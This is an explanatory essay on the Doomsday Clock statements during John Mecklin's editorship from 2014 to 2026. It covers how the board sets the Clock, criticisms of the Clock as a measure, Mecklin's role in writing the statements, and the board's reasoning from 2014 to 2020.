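# John Mecklin and the Doomsday Clock statements, 2014 to 2026

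## How the Doomsday Clock is set

The Doomsday Clock represents how close humanity is to a global catastrophe of its own making, with midnight as the catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and organisation that Manhattan Project scientists founded in Chicago in 1945, announces the Clock's time each January. A panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, chooses the time and explains it in a written statement. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) put the Clock closer to midnight than ever before. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief from 2014 to 2026, appears on the statements as editor.

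Midnight on the Doomsday Clock can represent the end of civilisation without human extinction. Mecklin told Salon in June 2026 that the Bulletin covers any technology that could end civilisation, even if some people survived (*Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*).

### From magazine cover to yearly announcement

The Clock began as cover art in 1947, when the Bulletin was changing from a newsletter into a magazine. Its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, for a design. She thought of using the symbol for uranium, then drew a clock to convey the urgency she heard in the scientists' debates. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight, the starting point for every later setting, because "it looked good to my eye". Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015,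 gives this account in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), a page of answers to readers' questions.

The hand first moved in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. It reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons. It moved to 17 minutes, its farthest from midnight, in 1991, when the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their strategic arsenals.

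Until 2007 the Clock's setting mainly reflected nuclear danger. Benedict wanted the Clock to be more prominent and to cover more threats. She told Mecklin in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025) that she had to persuade the board to accept a redesign and to include climate change and other technologies, and that some members feared this would dilute the Bulletin's mission. Michael Bierut of the design firm Pentagram redrew the Clock for free. On 17 January 2007 the Bulletin presented it at linked events in Washington and London and moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five. The board wrote in that year's statement, *5 minutes to midnight*, that the dangers of climate change were "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. Some members remained unconvinced, and Mecklin remembers them still arguing about climate change when he joined the Bulletin.

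### Who decides

Benedict writes in *Doomsday Clockwork* that Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's founding editor, set the clock's hand himself after talking with scientists and other experts in many countries, and that the Science and Security Board took over when he died in 1973. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin after Benedict, gave The Walrus the same history in *The Doomsday Clock*.

That account cannot be quite right, because the Science and Security Board did not exist in 1973. The Bulletin's page on the *Science and Security Board* traces it to a 2008 vote that split the original Board of Directors into the Governing Board, which looks after money and communications, and the Science and Security Board, which advises on editorial content and sets the Clock. Announcements from before and after the vote fit this date. The press release *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007)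 credits the decision to the Board of Directors, while Physics Today, in *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010), credits the Science and Security Board. Benedict and Bronson were most likely using the present name for the older body. If so, the editor set the Clock until 1973, the Board of Directors from then until 2008, and the Science and Security Board since.

The record of the early years is thinner. In *Doomsday Clockwork*, Benedict credits Rabinowitch with the 1949 move, but a year later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview* (2016), she said that nobody now knows who decided on it. The Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, credits the 1968 move to its "editors", in the plural. It is fair to say that a single editor set the Clock in this period, but this isn't documented for each move. Mecklin took over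 Rabinowitch's old job more than forty years after it had ceased to include the power to set the Clock.

### The yearly procedure

In April 2024 the Bulletin listed eighteen people on the Science and Security Board. The chair, Daniel Holz, is a University of Chicago physicist who works on gravitational waves. Other members included specialists in nuclear policy such as Steve Fetter, Scott Sagan and Jon Wolfsthal, climate scientists such as Inez Fung and Susan Solomon, the cyber policy scholar Herb Lin, and experts on medicine and biological defence. The list also included Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, and Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, as executive chair. No member's biography listed artificial intelligence as a main field, although the board's remit includes it under "disruptive technologies", the Bulletin's heading for technological dangers beyond nuclear weapons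 and climate change. The board also finds candidates for its own membership.

The fullest account of how the board chooses a time is Benedict's *After Hiroshima research interview* (2015) for London Bubble, a theatre company. The board meets twice a year and discusses the Clock both times. At one meeting, usually in November, it holds a symposium at which outside specialists and board members brief one another on weapons, climate, new technology and diplomacy for half a day or a little longer. The board then debates in closed session whether to move the hand. In the news explainer *What is doomsday clock* (2018), Bronson said that members review their concerns from a year earlier, then "come to a consensus" on the time and the main issues. A statement in the name of the whole board follows. Between meetings, members write to each other about events that might affect the setting.

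Members look at figures such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the rate of sea level rise, and consider whether governments keep their agreements. They have no formula for turning this evidence into a time. Benedict compares the process to a doctor reading test results, talking to the patient and making a diagnosis.

Mecklin was more guarded when the same interviewer asked him about the process on 1 September 2015, four weeks before the conversation with Benedict. In his *After Hiroshima Research interview* (2015), he first joked that he would have to kill anyone he told, then said that the board talks for hours, over a couple of meetings, with Bulletin staff and members of its other boards. He described the discussion as deep and at times impassioned. Beyond that, he said, the Bulletin treats the matter like the choice of a new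 pope, because it does not want people to get wrong ideas. Benedict later described the calendar and the order of events quite freely, so the secrecy seems to protect the debate itself. Neither explained what happens when members cannot agree, which other clock times the board had considered, or who the outside guests were.

The role of the Board of Sponsors is less clear. The yearly statements describe the setting as a decision made "in consultation with" this group of eminent scientists, whose first chair was Robert Oppenheimer. Benedict writes that the Science and Security Board seeks the sponsors' views, but she does not explain whether they see a proposed time, comment on a draft or give their opinion of the state of the world. The Bulletin advertises the group's Nobel laureates, whose number fell from 18 in January 2007 to 15 in the Bulletin's 2018 statement, nine in *Closer than ever*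 (2025) and eight in 2026.

### Thirteen settings

Mecklin was editor in chief for thirteen January settings of the clock. The last column of the table shows each move as a share of the previous time to midnight.

| January | Time to midnight | Move towards midnight | Share of remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 minutes | none | – |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 120 seconds | 40% |
| 2016 | 3 minutes | none | – |
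| 2017 | 2½ minutes | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 20% |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | none | – |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 17% |
| 2021 | 100 seconds | none | – |
| 2022 | 100 seconds | none | – |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | none | – |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds | 4.5% |

Between 2014 and 2026 the board moved the hand seven times, always towards midnight, by 215 seconds in all. More than half of that came in 2015. The average was about 18 seconds a year, and at that pace the hand would reach midnight before the end of 2030. If the board keeps finding the world more dangerous but wants to avoid reaching midnight, it has to take smaller steps. In 2020 it began to count in seconds. Bronson defended the change in the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020) by comparing it to American football,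 where teams play differently after the two-minute warning, a break before the last stretch of each half.

The significance of a one-second move depends on what the seconds represent. If they measure danger, the move from 90 to 89 implies that the board can distinguish two states of the world about one per cent apart. No panel working by discussion and consensus can be that precise, and the Bulletin does not claim to be. In its timeline, it argues instead that the world is already so close to catastrophe that even a one-second move should be taken as a sign of extreme danger.

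On that reading, only the direction of the move matters. The board could have moved the hand back or left it at 90 seconds for a third year, so readers did learn from the 2025 move that the board thought 2024 had made things worse. They learned little more, because a hand at 90 seconds had already signalled extreme danger. The four-second move in 2026 presumably means that the board thought the following year was worse still, since it could have moved the hand by one second again. But the sizes of the moves can't be compared over a longer span. The hand moved 120 seconds in 2015 and one second in 2025, and nobody on the board has suggested that the news behind the earlier move was 120 times as bad.

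### The Clock as a measure

In *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (February 2026), a writer at the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money admitted having no idea what a four-second change from 89 seconds could mean. The writer preferred the older Clock, as a record of what experts thought about the probability of nuclear war, but wrongly recalled that it had come closest to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis. The hand stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis because, as Benedict explains, too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. It moved back to twelve minutes in 1963, after the superpowers had installed a hotline and signed a test ban.

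The correction does little to make the Clock a better measure. The Cuban missile crisis could have ended in nuclear war, yet its only effect on the Clock was a later move away from midnight. In January 2007, a far quieter month, the hand stood two minutes closer to midnight than it had in October 1962. Benedict's answer is that the board studies trends and past events and does not make forecasts. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, also said at the 2026 announcement that the Clock "does not predict the future", as Levy (2026) reported in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*. The Clock therefore gives no probability and has no fixed unit, so settings from different decades should not be compared on one scale.

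The physicist Lawrence Krauss came to doubt the Clock. In January 2018, when he chaired the Board of Sponsors, a reporter who thought the Clock unscientific called him for a defence of it, as the reporter recounts in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*. Two years later, Krauss wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it was "time to retire the clock", in a passage reproduced on the blog Brane Space (2020). His is one dissent among many sponsors, but he knew the consultation at first hand, having been a sponsor for a dozen years and chaired the board from 2009 through 2018.

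Widening the Clock's scope in 2007 also created a problem of time scales. Mecklin said of nuclear war in 2015 that "if it happens it's going to happen quick", whereas the board's 2007 statement described climate harm over three to four decades. A single hand cannot show both time scales. If the danger of war fell while the climate outlook worsened, the hand might not move, and a reader who saw only the time would conclude that nothing had changed. Benedict replies that the dangers feed each other: scarce water could lead to war, and more nuclear reactors could spread the means to make weapons. She compares ranking them to standing in a burning house and debating whether it is better to die from smoke or a falling timber. Her argument is a good reason to treat the dangers together in one statement, but a weaker reason to add them up in one number.

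No published rule converts evidence into seconds, so critics with opposing worldviews can find opposite faults in the same setting. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) that the hand was moving on an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events". The American Spectator made a similar charge in *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* and pointed out that Brown, the executive chair, is not a scientist. Benjamin and Davies (2025), writing from the peace movement, complained in *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting* that a one-second move was absurdly small for a statement so full of dire warnings. They suspected the board of hedging to avoid looking foolish if the world survived.

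The charge of party bias is the easiest of these to test, at least roughly. The moves of 2015 and 2023 came under Democratic presidents, Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and account for 130 of the 215 seconds. Mecklin told his interviewer in 2015 that the board included supporters of nuclear power, and weapons experts who were not at all naive about disarmament. But one of the Bulletin's older defences is now weaker. Benedict wrote in 2015 that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as towards it, but it has not moved away since 2010.

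Mecklin answered the critics in the Salon interview, shortly before he retired. He granted that the Clock is a metaphor and "not a scientific calculation". He described it as a judgement by about eighteen of the best experts in their fields, and said it explains existential risk to between the high tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of people. He asked what else reaches that many.

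Mecklin's concession answers the complaint that the Clock is a bad instrument, since he does not defend it as one. It also makes precision to the second harder to justify, because a metaphor does not need it. His point about reach is a serious answer to those who, like Krauss, would retire the Clock. However, he gave no source for the figure, and Benjamin and Davies, as well as the writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money, thought recent announcements had failed to have the intended effect. The value of that reach also depends on what people take from the news. *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018), an essay in Scientific American, argued that the Clock undermines the Bulletin's stated aim of putting events in context.

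Mecklin offered nothing new on the mixing of fast and slow dangers. His answer to the complaint that outsiders cannot check the result rests on the experts' standing, which the Heritage Foundation and The American Spectator dispute. Readers who do not take the board's judgement on trust can assess the result only by its published reasons.

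## What Mecklin did as editor of the statements

For twelve years, Mecklin edited the statements in which the board gave its reasons for the Clock's setting. He was a journalist with degrees in psychology and public administration. He had been an investigative reporter at the Houston Post and had covered the Persian Gulf War from Saudi Arabia and Iraq. He then edited newsweeklies in San Francisco and Phoenix; High Country News, which reports on the American West; and Miller-McCune, a magazine about research on policy problems. This account of his career comes from *John Mecklin*, the Bulletin's page about him.

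Mecklin told London Bubble that he first came across the Bulletin in the early 1990s, when one of his writers was researching a story about a tactical weapon and showed him the magazine's articles. The magazine was rebuilding when he joined in 2011. His predecessor, Mindy Kay Bricker, recalled in *Farewell, but not goodbye* (2013) that the other editors had left almost at once in 2010 and that she began as the only member of the editorial staff. Mecklin remembers everybody "doing about 12 jobs at once".

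As deputy editor, Mecklin oversaw coverage of biological and chemical weapons and emerging threats, and he conceived a three-issue series on the future of nuclear power in Germany, France and the United States after the Fukushima accident. The Bulletin announced his promotion in *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013). He became editor on 1 January 2014, days before that month's Clock announcement. The board usually holds its symposium in November, so most of the work on the 2014 setting probably took place under Bricker.

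### Who writes the statement

The title page lists the Science and Security Board first, then the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and then, on a separate line, "Editor, John Mecklin". The credit goes back at least to *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) and last appears on the statement of 27 January 2026. The 2016 statement, *It is still three minutes to midnight*, appears on the Bulletin's website as a memorandum from the board to "leaders and citizens of the world".

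An editor's credit can cover anything from correcting punctuation to writing the whole text. The best evidence of what Mecklin did comes from Bronson, who thanked him by name in the letters that opened the statements of 2017 to 2020. In 2017 she praised him for "pulling together this document" and reflecting the board's views. In *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), she wrote that his "talented pen" had "as always" helped to combine wide-ranging contributions so that a large group of experts could speak with one voice. In *A new abnormal* (2019), she said he had helped to blend different viewpoints into "a unified statement—no easy feat". She went furthest in *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), where she called him "the writer of this report".

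The word "writer" may be generous, as thank-you notes often are, and Bronson's 2020 letter also thanked the board for "producing this statement". Still, it would be an odd word for someone who had only tidied up other people's drafts. The Bulletin used a similar description in 2026, when it advertised for Mecklin's successor. The duties listed in the advertisement, *Editor-in-Chief*, include consulting members of both boards about existential risk and serving as "principal editor and co-author" of the yearly statement. These are the next editor's duties, but they are presumably based on the job Mecklin had done for twelve years.

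Mecklin wrote the 2020 statement, according to Bronson, and he did at least a good part of the writing in the three years before. How the work was otherwise divided is undocumented. The "contributions" Bronson mentioned could have been passages written by the specialists on each subject, notes, or simply what people said in the meetings. She did not explain who revised Mecklin's text or how the board settled disagreements over wording. The board presumably approves text published in its name, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' list of the board's duties does not include writing or approving the statement.

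The advertisement gives the editor in chief "final editorial authority" over everything the Bulletin publishes and makes the editor answerable to the president and CEO. It leaves unclear whether that authority extended to the Clock statement. If it did, Mecklin could have overruled a board member on the wording of a sentence, though not on the time. It is hard to believe he would have done so against the wishes of the whole board, and there is no known case of it.

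The phrase "new abnormal" became the title of the January 2019 statement. Mecklin may have decided to put it there, but he did not coin it. Bronson wrote in her letter that month that the board had begun to call the state of the world a "new abnormal" as it prepared for its first Clock discussions in the autumn of 2018.

Sources outside the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists often overstate Mecklin's role. The Transcend Media Service reposted the 2020 statement under his name, and an online bibliography lists him as the author of the 2022 statement, *At doom's doorstep*. Readers who rely on these entries will mistake a panel's judgement for one journalist's, even if Mecklin did write many of the sentences.

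### Bronson's letters

Bronson's letters are separate from the statements they introduce. She signed them, wrote partly in the first person and dated them from Chicago. She was executive director for the 2017 letter and president and CEO for the later three. The practice began before 2017, since a note on the 2016 statement mentions an executive director's statement in the printable version. It had stopped by 2021. In *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), the board's text comes directly after the title page and a short note about the Clock.

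Some of what Bronson wrote was routine for a nonprofit, such as thanks to the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and other donors, but she also made arguments of her own. In 2017 she illustrated the danger of fake news with the example of a Pakistani minister who had tweeted about his country's nuclear weapons in response to an invented story about Israel. In 2020 she directed the climate activist Greta Thunberg's "How dare you?" at leaders who failed to act. Parts of that year's letter reappear almost word for word in her message for the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2019*.

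The end of the letters makes Mecklin's work harder to reconstruct. The descriptions of him pulling together, blending and writing the text all come from one colleague and cover only four of the thirteen statements. Bronson's "as always" in 2018 and the wording of the 2026 advertisement suggest that he worked in much the same way before and after those four, but they don't prove it.

### The January announcement

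The Bulletin held its first press conference about the Clock in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation paid for it. Benedict, who worked at the foundation then, told Mecklin that the press coverage showed her how powerful the symbol could be. CNN broadcast her much larger 2007 launch live. By Mecklin's time, the announcement had well-known guests.

In 2016 the Bulletin split the event between the National Press Club in Washington and a panel at Stanford University. According to the press release (Sinclaire, 2016), the Stanford panellists were California governor Jerry Brown, former secretary of state George Shultz and former defence secretary William Perry. A news photograph shows Mecklin and Lynn Eden, also of the Bulletin, unveiling the Clock at Stanford beside the three politicians.

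The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) made that year's announcement in Washington. A photograph in *The Doomsday Clock in 2020* (2020) shows Brown, by then the Bulletin's executive chair, revealing the Clock with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ban Ki-moon, a former secretary-general of the United Nations. People elsewhere could watch a webcast, which the Bulletin advertised to reporters on Business Wire.

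Reporters and other organisations quoted Bronson, among others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, quoted her in *The Time is 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020) as warning that "the world is headed into an unregulated nuclear environment". Those words are also in the nuclear section of the 2020 statement, and the 2019 statement has nearly the same sentence. Language that Mecklin had edited, and perhaps written, was therefore presented to the public as Bronson's warning. This is normal in press work, but it means that counting quotations of Mecklin could understate his share in the Clock's message.

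Alexandra Bell started as president and CEO just after the 2025 announcement on 28 January, the New York Times reported in an article that Portside republished as *It's 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*. Bell spoke at the 2026 announcement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) told its newsletter readers that the event would include remarks from Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and from members of the Science and Security Board.

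The choice of speakers follows the Bulletin's formal division of duties, under which the board speaks for the Bulletin at public events, and especially to the media, in coordination with the president and CEO. A physicist or a specialist in biological defence can answer a reporter's question about their own field with more authority than an editor can, and a former head of government attracts press coverage. Mecklin has no role on stage in the 2020 photograph or the 2026 newsletter. That is weak evidence that he was absent, since he could have moderated a discussion or taken reporters' questions without appearing in either. The photograph from Stanford shows that he did not always stay in the background.

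### His opinions and the board's

In interviews Mecklin usually made clear when he was giving the board's view and when he was giving his own. In 2015 an interviewer from London Bubble asked him why nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He first set out the case that deterrence had prevented it. He then said his own opinion was "probably less important" because he was "just the editor", a phrase he repeated a few minutes later. He thought deterrence had worked, but with "more than a smidgeon of luck". When the interviewer asked about artificial intelligence, he first explained that the board was split on whether it was an existential threat, then gave his own view.

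In June 2026 Mecklin spoke to Salon of "my science and security board". The possessive probably reflects an older habit in the job. The Science and Security Board is also the magazine's editorial advisory board, and in 2013 Bricker had called its members "my editorial board" and written that they advised her at any hour of the day or night. When Mecklin explained the 85-second setting, he referred to the board as "they". He said they viewed the nuclear risk as very extreme, gave their reasons, and then added that he too thought it was a dangerous time.

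Mecklin was blunter when speaking for himself than the statements are. In the same interview he called the American plan to make new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, "the stupidest program the government has ever engaged in". He was retiring as editor, and nothing suggests he was speaking for the eighteen experts.

In a Reuters commentary that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists among his recent work, Mecklin argued that the North Korean nuclear "crisis" was an illusion, and that the situation was really a standoff with a great deal of bluster. In its 2018 statement, the Bulletin put North Korea at the head of the year's dangers and warned that rhetoric and provocation on both sides had made accidental nuclear war more likely. Both texts treat bluster as a poor substitute for diplomacy, but the commentary is less alarmed. Mecklin may have written it before the North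 Korean tests of late 2017, in which case he could simply have changed his mind. Otherwise, he edited a statement that was more alarmed than he was.

### The readers he wanted

Mecklin told London Bubble that the Bulletin had a "dual mission". The scientists want to give policymakers information that they hope will lead them to act, and to inform the public so that voters will put pressure on officials who don't act. The statements address the same two audiences, the "leaders and citizens of the world".

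Mecklin thought that the public and policymakers both knew less than they should. One of the magazine's most-read articles in the year before the interview described what a single Russian warhead would do to New York, and many of the readers who responded had not known that one weapon could be so destructive. He said the average policymaker did not grasp it either. The Clock helped with the first step, getting people's attention. After the 2015 move, people who wanted to know the reason for it made hundreds of thousands of visits to the Bulletin's website. Ten years later, he told Benedict that strangers at parties look blank when he names the magazine, but then recognise the Doomsday Clock.

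The readership grew a great deal while he was there. In December 2025 Mecklin estimated that the website alone had roughly 600,000 readers a month, 15 or 20 times the number when he arrived, which implies a starting point of 30,000 to 40,000. About half were outside the United States, and about half were under 35. The advertisement for his successor puts the readership at more than 500,000 a month. Mecklin's starting date for the growth also varied. He told Benedict it began when he "got there", which was 2011, but gave Salon the same multiple from 2014, when he became the top editor. These are the Bulletin's own rough numbers, but the growth would still be large if they were off by a few years or a hundred thousand readers.

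It is harder to say how much Mecklin contributed to the growth. He attributed the international and young audience mostly to the decision to go digital, which Benedict made before Mecklin arrived. In the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, Bell credited her predecessors with expanding the readership.

Even after that growth, the website's 600,000 monthly readers are about one per cent or less of the Clock's audience as Mecklin estimates it. January is surely busier than most months, and many people read passages of the statement in the news. But most people who hear the Clock's time each year probably never open the text that Mecklin edited.

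## The statements of 2014 to 2020

Between January 2014 and January 2020, the board moved the Clock from five minutes to 100 seconds before midnight. Throughout, it treated nuclear weapons and climate change as the two gravest dangers. At first it said they were growing mostly because governments were doing too little. By 2020 it was blaming governments for dismantling the agreements that had kept the dangers in check, and for lying to the public about both dangers.

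### Five minutes, then three

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014) is a letter from the board to Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, and the members of the Security Council. It begins with nuclear weapons, where the board saw some progress in an interim deal on Iran's nuclear programme and in President Obama's proposal to lower the limit on American and Russian deployed strategic warheads from 1,550 each to 1,000. But Russia then gave asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American secrets, and Obama called off a summit with Vladimir Putin. Little had happened since. Efforts to cut carbon emissions had largely stalled too. The board called the handling of nuclear danger "business-as-usual" and kept the Clock at five minutes to midnight.

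The board made requests that suited diplomats. It wanted the United States and Russia to resume arms talks, scrap missile defences and lower the alert levels of their weapons. The press release, *Top scientists ask UN leaders to act on nuclear weapons, climate change* (2014), led with these demands. The board also asked for talks on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, leadership on climate change, and new rules and institutions for emerging technology.

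From 2015 the board addressed the public as well as leaders, and asked citizens to press their governments to act.

In *Three Minutes and Counting*, Eden, Rosner and colleagues (2015) put climate change first. American government scientists had found 2014 to be the hottest year in 134 years of records. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had warned of 3 to 8 degrees Celsius of warming by the end of the century without urgent cuts in emissions. The board pointed out that warming on that scale had ended the last ice age. It was unimpressed by a new climate agreement between the United States and China, in which the United States promised to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, less than the 30 per cent Obama had offered five years before.

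The board's other main criticism was of nuclear modernisation, the rebuilding of missiles, bombers and submarines so that they last decades longer. The American programme alone would cost about $355 billion over ten years, and every other nuclear state had one of its own. The board objected both to the expense and to the effect on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers that joined promised to disarm. If they plainly intend to keep their weapons indefinitely, they undermine the bargain that discourages other countries from building any.

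The board had already made much of this case in 2014, when it complained of climate inaction and slow disarmament but left the clock unchanged. Its complaints about American modernisation and the confrontation over Ukraine were new, though Ukraine got only part of a sentence near the end. The board wrote that its concern had grown over several years, so the two-minute move looks more like a delayed reaction to a long trend than a response to the events of 2014. Borenstein (2015), in *Atomic Scientists*, reported that other experts thought the new setting far too gloomy.

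Mecklin might have ranked the dangers differently from the board. When he told London Bubble that September why the clock had moved, he mentioned both Russia's conduct and the failure of the major economies to act on climate change, but he considered the nuclear threat much more direct and immediate. The board's first request in 2015 was for a cap on emissions that would keep warming below 2 degrees. It then asked for cuts in spending on nuclear modernisation, followed by disarmament talks, the disposal of nuclear waste, and institutions to deal with the misuse of new technologies.

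### Why Iran and Paris were not enough

Diplomats then reached two agreements the board had wanted. In July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme, and in December nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris climate agreement. In January 2016 the board called the agreements "small bright spots" and kept the clock at three minutes to midnight.

The 2016 statement on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists comes unusually close to showing how the board weighed good news against bad. On climate change, the board weighed the Paris agreement against projected emissions. Even if every country kept its pledge, the world would use half of its remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 2 degrees by 2025 and three-quarters by 2030, and the agreement had no effective means of enforcement. The board concluded that climate change gave it no reason to move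 the clock's hand in either direction. On nuclear weapons, it weighed the Iran deal against worsening relations between Russia and the West. Turkey, a NATO member, had shot down a Russian warplane, and Washington and Moscow were both still modernising their arsenals. North Korea had also tested another bomb in the month the statement came out. The board judged that the bad news at least cancelled out the good.

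That is a fair verdict on Paris, since countries had only pledged to cut emissions. It is harder to accept for Iran, because the board believed the deal had ended decades of uncertainty about what Iran could build. The hand was moved back in 1963 for a hotline and a test ban, neither of which had removed any warheads. The difference may be that the two superpowers made the 1963 agreements with each other, whereas by 2015 they were drifting apart, though the board did not make that comparison.

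The board worried that people would take its decision not to move the clock as reassurance, and wrote that the decision was "not good news". Sinclaire told reporters that the statement opened with a warning that three minutes to midnight was too close, but the version on the website opens with the two agreements, and the warning comes in the last section.

The 2016 requests largely repeat those of 2015, with a new one for serious dialogue with North Korea and climate change moved from first place to fourth. The board criticised the American Republican Party as the only party in the world that would not acknowledge human-caused climate change as a problem. Critics who accuse the board of political bias could reasonably quote that passage, though the board also criticised the Obama administration. It called the administration's modernisation plans indefensible and thought its naval patrols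 in the South China Sea could escalate into a major conflict.

### Half a minute for words

On 26 January 2017, six days after Donald Trump became president, the board announced that it had moved the hand by 30 seconds, the first move of less than a minute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained that the move was small partly because Trump had had little time to take official action.

The board acknowledged that one person's statements, particularly those of someone not yet in office, had not influenced the Clock before, but it argued that "words matter" and gave examples. Trump had talked about expanding the American arsenal, suggested that Japan and South Korea acquire nuclear weapons, and dismissed the conclusions of intelligence experts. Two of his nominees, for the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, had disputed basic climate science.

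The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. The board wrote that governments value predictability in nuclear policy because a miscommunication could be catastrophic. Deterrence depends on what each side expects the other to do, so a careless remark by a president can increase the danger before any policy changes. The argument is weaker for climate change, because a nominee's doubts about the science add no carbon dioxide to the atmosphere until the government acts on them. Global emissions had also been roughly flat in 2016.

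Besides Trump's words, the board cited the conclusion of American intelligence agencies that Russia had intervened in the election to help him. It argued that hacking and fake news threaten democracy because voters need to be informed when they choose policies, including those on nuclear weapons and climate change. Over the next three years, the board developed this idea that deception makes other dangers harder to manage.

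The board's tone towards governments also hardened. In 2015 it had accused leaders of failing to act, but it now wrote that they had "actually increased" the risks through provocative statements and disregard for science. It also asked the Trump administration by name to accept that climate change was real.

The 2017 statement was the last of the seven with a section on nuclear power. The board had discussed reactor safety and waste every year since 2014, and in 2017 it calculated that the world would have to at least triple its nuclear capacity within 50 years to supply just 6 per cent of the needed cuts in emissions. That meant building a new one-gigawatt plant every several weeks. Later statements dropped the subject and gave more space to disinformation.

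### 2018 and 2019 side by side

In January 2018 the board moved the hand another 30 seconds, to two minutes to midnight, and a year later left it there. The 2018 and 2019 statements share an editor, many board members and some nearly identical sentences, so changes in the reasoning are easy to see.

| | January 2018 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Nuclear danger, starting with North Korea | Nuclear weapons and climate change, both made worse by information warfare |
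| North Korea | Advanced tests and a risk of accidental war | Calmer language, but no lasting limits on its programme |
| Iran nuclear deal | American support uncertain | The United States has left |
| Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles | In dispute | The United States plans to withdraw |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | Rising again in 2017 | Rising for a second year |
| Requests | Ten, the first three about North Korea | Six, starting with US-Russian arms control |

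The case for moving the clock in 2018 rested mainly on events. North Korea had tested what experts believed was a true thermonuclear device in September 2017, and in November a missile with an estimated range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Trump and Kim Jong-un were exchanging threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the nuclear, climate and technological dangers would have justified the move by themselves. It also cited a breakdown in international order that the United States had made worse. Allies and adversaries could no longer tell which American statements were serious. The board called Trump "undisciplined and disruptive", and its first request was that he stop provoking North Korea.

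By January 2019 the most urgent of these dangers had eased. Trump and Kim had met in Singapore, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists acknowledged that the threats of 2017 were largely gone. If the Clock had depended on North Korea alone, the board should have moved the hand back, but it had good grounds for leaving it in place. North Korea had accepted no lasting limits, the United States had abandoned the Iran deal and planned to leave the missile treaty, and emissions were still rising.

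The core of the "new abnormal", however, was information warfare, the use of propaganda and lies to advance a country's or a leader's interests. The board wrote in its opening paragraph that this was making every other danger worse. Leaders dismissed unwelcome facts as fake news and presented their own lies as truth. Social media let them reach huge audiences cheaply and aim separate messages at narrow groups. The board argued that people who no longer agree on facts cannot act together against nuclear war or climate change. It admitted that propaganda was old, but thought it had grown enough in volume and speed to become a different kind of problem. In her letter, Bronson described a time when fact was becoming indistinguishable from fiction.

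The board had already written in 2017 and 2018 that democracies need informed voters to make decisions about nuclear weapons and climate change. In 2019 it gave this argument far more prominence, with little new evidence that the problem had grown. It could cite treaties, tests and emissions for nuclear weapons and climate change, but for information warfare it offered no estimate of how many people believed the lies and no nuclear or climate decision that had demonstrably been decided by one. Its most concrete example was Trump saying "I don't believe it" about a climate assessment by his own government's agencies. This shows that a president rejected evidence, but not that a disinformation campaign had persuaded him to.

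The proposed remedy also became weaker as the diagnosis became more serious. In 2018 the board asked the international community to establish protocols to penalise the misuse of information technology, but in 2019 it asked for talks aimed at establishing norms. The board also criticised Facebook and Google by name in its 2018 statement for being slow to protect users from manipulation, but named neither company in the 2019 statement.

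An unchanged setting can suggest that things are stable, a problem the board had also faced in 2016. The board wanted readers to see two years at two minutes as a warning, and the phrase "new abnormal" in the title helped by telling them that part of the danger was getting used to the situation.

### From minutes to seconds

In January 2020 the board moved the hand by 20 seconds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described nuclear war and climate change as two existential dangers made worse by a "threat multiplier", cyber-enabled information warfare, which weakens society's ability to respond. The term makes the relationship clearer than it had been in 2019. A threat multiplier makes other threats more likely or harder to control, even if it could not end civilisation itself. The board's new example was deepfakes, false recordings that are very hard to detect. A convincing fake could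 provoke a government into war, or confuse the public so much that nothing gets done.

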